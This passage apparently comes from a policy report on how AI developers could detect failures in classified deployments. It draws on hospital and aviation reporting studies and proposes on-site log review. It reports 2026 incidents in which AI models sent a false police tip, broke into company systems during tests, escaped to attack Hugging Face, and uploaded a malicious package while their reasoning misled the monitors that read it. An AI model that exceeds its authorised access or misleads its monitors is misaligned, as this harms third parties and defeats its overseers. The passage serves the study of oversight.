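| Record review guided by clues | 354 |
| Automated search of discharge codes | 35 |
| Voluntary staff reports | 4 |

The staff reports were few, and they also missed the worst cases. Record review found four deaths and 14 events in which patients needed life-saving treatment, while the voluntary reports included no events of either kind. At one hospital, a separate team then reviewed all the available information on the same patients. The trigger tool had identified 94.9% of the patients this team found to have been harmed by care, and the voluntary reports had identified none.

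These hospitals had strong safety programmes, so this was a fair test of their reporting systems. The three counts in the table add up to exactly 393, so either no two methods found the same event or the researchers counted some events twice. If there was no overlap, even the four staff reports revealed harm that a careful reading of the records had missed.

The automated search's poor results are a reason to doubt that software alone can monitor a model. A broader set of discharge codes, tried at only one hospital, did better. It identified 46.6% of the patients harmed, but it also wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. In the invented agency, a classifier with that false-alarm rate would produce nearly 200,000 false flags a month, which would take about 16,500 hours to review. However, a classifier that reads the whole exchange has much more information than a discharge code, which is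 a crude summary. The successful method combined complete records, clues about where to look, and trained reviewers who read what the clues pointed to.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has studied the same problem nationally. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), investigators took harmful events they had already identified in a representative sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008 and asked the hospitals for any incident reports about those events. The hospitals' systems had captured an estimated 14% of the events.

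The hospitals' administrators explained why staff had not reported the other events. For 61% of all the events, staff had not thought there was anything to report. For another 25%, staff usually reported such events but had not done so this time. HealthExec's *OIG: Only 14% of patient harm events are reported* says that the investigators contacted 189 hospitals and that staff had reported only two of the 18 most serious events, which ended in permanent disability or death.

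A later review, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), is somewhat more encouraging because it implies that hospitals captured about half. It included events found through other surveillance systems as well as incident reports, so staff have not necessarily become three or four times better at reporting. Many of the missed events did not meet a hospital's own narrow definition of harm. An AI developer could have the same problem if its engineers count only crashes and refusals as failures and don't report a summary with one wrong date.

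HHS OIG has also studied hospitals' reports to state governments, which are somewhat like an agency's reports to a developer. *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* found that state rules in 2008 required reports of about 12% of harmful events nationally, but hospitals reported only 1%, mostly because their own systems had not detected the events. A contract that required an agency to report failures to the developer would probably have the same limit, because the agency can't report failures it hasn't noticed.

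### How far the hospital figures carry over

Nurses and doctors spend much of the day near their patients, so somebody could have observed nearly all of the events. The 14% from the 2012 study is therefore roughly the chance of noticing an event multiplied by the chance of reporting it. In the invented agency that product is 20%, so the example is not especially pessimistic about engineers. At 14%, the developer would receive 0.14 reports a month, and the chance of a month with no reports would be 87%. At the 1% that Classen and colleagues found, that chance would be 99%.

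There are good reasons to expect engineers to report failures more reliably than hospital staff report harm. Classen and colleagues counted harm from medical care whether or not it was preventable, and a nurse may reasonably not regard a well-known side effect as an incident. Engineers are also on site partly to find faults, while nurses have patients to look after.

Record review probably also works better in hospitals than it would for language models, because a patient's record continues after the mistake. If a nurse gives the wrong drug on Monday, the same file contains Tuesday's laboratory result and Wednesday's antidote. A model's log usually ends with its answer, and whatever the analyst did with that answer is somewhere else. The hospital evidence therefore strongly supports the claim that voluntary reports miss most failures, but the ratio of nearly 90 to 1 between record review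 and staff reports probably overstates what an AI developer would gain from logs.

### Crew reports and flight data

Airlines also use both reports and logs. In the United States, crews can send confidential reports to a system that NASA has run since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that crews report within ten days. Many airlines run software that checks the data aircraft record on every flight and flags any flight that exceeds set limits, for example by approaching the runway too fast or too steeply.

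The software flags a fast approach even if the crew didn't think about it again. The crew can explain causes that the data doesn't show, for example that a controller kept them high until the last few miles. They can also report a near miss that left no trace in the data, such as when one pilot misread a confusing chart and the other corrected the mistake. Comparing the totals is less informative here than in hospitals, because each source contains many events that the other wasn't designed to record.

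The way airlines connect logs with reports is more useful for AI developers. US airlines usually show managers flight data without the pilots' names. A "gatekeeper", often a representative of the pilots' union, can identify the crew and ask them in confidence what happened. An agency could similarly let one trusted reader trace a bad summary to the analyst who received it and talk to her without telling her supervisor. This would protect analysts who show engineers their mistakes.

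The flight-data software's task is easier than a classifier's, though, because an airline can specify a safe landing speed in advance. Nobody can specify a similar limit for whether a summary is correct, so a reviewer still has to check it against the source documents.

### What developers' own logs have missed

Even complete logs can go unread. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, writing as though it might know something about a real killing. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks and carried them out on random webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

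Anthropic had set up the test itself, with no customer or secrecy law to hinder it. It still did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later, and it told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had also had a record of the tip all along, but the website had marked it as spam and nobody had looked at it.

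Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic may also watch its customers' use more closely than its own tests. An engineer inside a customer's office would not have helped, since the model was not working for a customer. But the case shows that logs are not enough on their own, because somebody still has to decide what to search for.

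In Anthropic's more serious incidents, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that ran with internet access by mistake. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, which Anthropic found in August. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

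Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to its September assessment of the incidents. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. At five minutes a transcript, human reviewers would have needed about 770,000 hours, or a year's work for some 400 people. An agency that wants to search its logs on this scale therefore needs a capable model to review them and enough computing power on the classified network to run it.

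But a model can mislead the software that reviews it. In the worst of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read such reasoning after the fact. They would have caught the other incidents they were tested on but missed this one, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, did catch this behaviour reliably.

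The people affected by a failure sometimes notice it before the developer does. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion largely with its own AI-based defences and disclosed it on 16 July, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Five days later, OpenAI and Hugging Face jointly attributed the attack to OpenAI's models. According to a briefing by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible about a week after the models escaped. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then.

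This is a point in favour of people affected by a model's actions, but Hugging Face relied on its own monitoring rather than on somebody happening to look. An agency whose model sends messages or changes files would likewise need records from the systems the model acts on, as well as a record of what the model wrote.

### Cleared staff who read the logs on site

An agency and a developer could combine engineers' reports with logs without taking any secret material off the agency's network. Cleared staff would read the logs there, and only counts and invented test passages would leave, after the usual review for release.

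Engineers' reports and logs would each make the other more useful. The engineer who checked 200 summaries by hand found that the model had dropped a "not" in six. With access to the logs, she could have a program list every long summary from the past three months that contains fewer negatives than its source. Reviewers would check the list, and within a few days she might know whether the fault affects one language or all of them. If the logs showed that one office's use had halved in a week, she could walk over and ask why.

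She could also start sooner, because a search on the agency's own network can begin as soon as an engineer notices a failure, without anything having to leave the network. In the invented agency, the engineers notice a failure about once every two months, but the developer hears of one only every five months.

The classifier's flags take about 178 hours a month to review. The reviewers should also check some exchanges that the classifier passed. A random sample of 1,000 would take another 83 hours and would have a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a fault that occurs at least once in 330 exchanges. All this work would need about two full-time reviewers, plus a few more to cover absences and different specialities.

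The random sample would still miss rare faults. The 60 failures that the classifier misses are about one in 33,000 unflagged exchanges, so reviewers would have to check about 100,000 of these exchanges for a 95% chance of finding even one failure. Checking a long summary of a Farsi message would also probably take more than five minutes, and only someone who reads Farsi could do it. The agency's own analysts may be in shorter supply than anyone else the plan needs.

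The logs need to include the prompt, the model's version and instructions, the documents it received, every action it took with its tools, and its answer. The agency also has to keep them long enough to investigate failures that are discovered late. If it deleted them after 60 days, no logs would remain of a failure that took as long to discover as the Philadelphia tip.

The reviewers would need permission to read exchanges from every office. Such broad access is risky because someone who reads a random sample of everything would soon know more about the agency's work than most of its senior officials, and would be an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service. The agency could reduce the risk by having its own staff read the exchanges first and call in the vendor's people only for those that look like faults in the model. It might let only its own staff read exchanges from the most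 closely guarded compartments.

The agency would have to agree to this arrangement, preferably in the contract so that a new official could not end it at will. People who read logs afterwards cannot block anything, so the Department of War has less reason to refuse log review than a veto, though it may still not want a vendor to see how it uses a model.

The contract should also specify who chooses the sample. If officials pick the exchanges, the developer again sees only what the customer wants it to see. Software could draw them at random from all offices, and the agency could at least tell the developer if it excludes some offices.

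A fixed sample size would solve one problem with releasing counts. If reviewers always check exactly 1,000 exchanges, the number checked does not rise before an operation, so it does not reveal how busy the agency is. A typical monthly report might give the model version, the number of mistakes of each kind per 1,000 exchanges, and a few invented passages that reproduce those mistakes. With 30 mistakes in 1,000 exchanges, the true rate is probably between about 2% and 4%, which is precise enough to show that a new version is much worse, but not that it is slightly better.

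### How the arrangement could fail

Reviewers who find that 14 out of 15 flags are false alarms may start to dismiss them all. The agency can test for this by secretly adding known failures to the flags they review. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted failures, they are missing about 30% of the real ones too.

The classifier could also go out of date. If the developer discovers a new kind of fault in its commercial model, it has to send an updated classifier into the classified network and get it approved there. Until then, reviewers will see a misleadingly low count. A reviewing model could also share the blind spots of the model it reviews, particularly if the same developer trained both. Using a rival developer's model would help, as would showing the reviewing model the first model's actions but not its stated reasons.

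The reports may also arrive without anyone acting on them. HHS OIG found that hospitals investigated few of the harmful events they captured, and that even fewer led to improvements. Two reviewers and a monthly count would be of little use if the developer's training staff had no time to look at the results. The agency could reasonably ask the developer to say, for each fault, whether it had reproduced the fault and which version would contain the fix.

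Finally, the agency could stop releasing the counts. An official would be most tempted to delay a release when the month's count was embarrassing, and the developer could not tell a deliberate delay from a slow review. A fixed publication date would make a delay more obvious, but it could not force the agency to publish.

### Whether anybody does this

No developer or agency has publicly described a classified deployment that does all of these things. OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War comes closest because it has both classifiers and cleared staff, but OpenAI does not say who reads the logs or whether counts of ordinary mistakes leave the network. Claude Gov had one part of this, a score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores.

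The best published example comes from outside classified work. After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, wide access to its transcripts, including some from before or after the incidents. Anthropic employees are also allowed to share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

This investigation covers past incidents rather than monitoring continuously, and Anthropic could agree to it without asking a government. But it has the main elements: the records stay with the organisation that owns them, and outsiders with permission read them and can question the people who were there. It also helped before METR started work, because Anthropic found the transcripts its first search had missed, and with them the January break-in, while preparing the files for METR.
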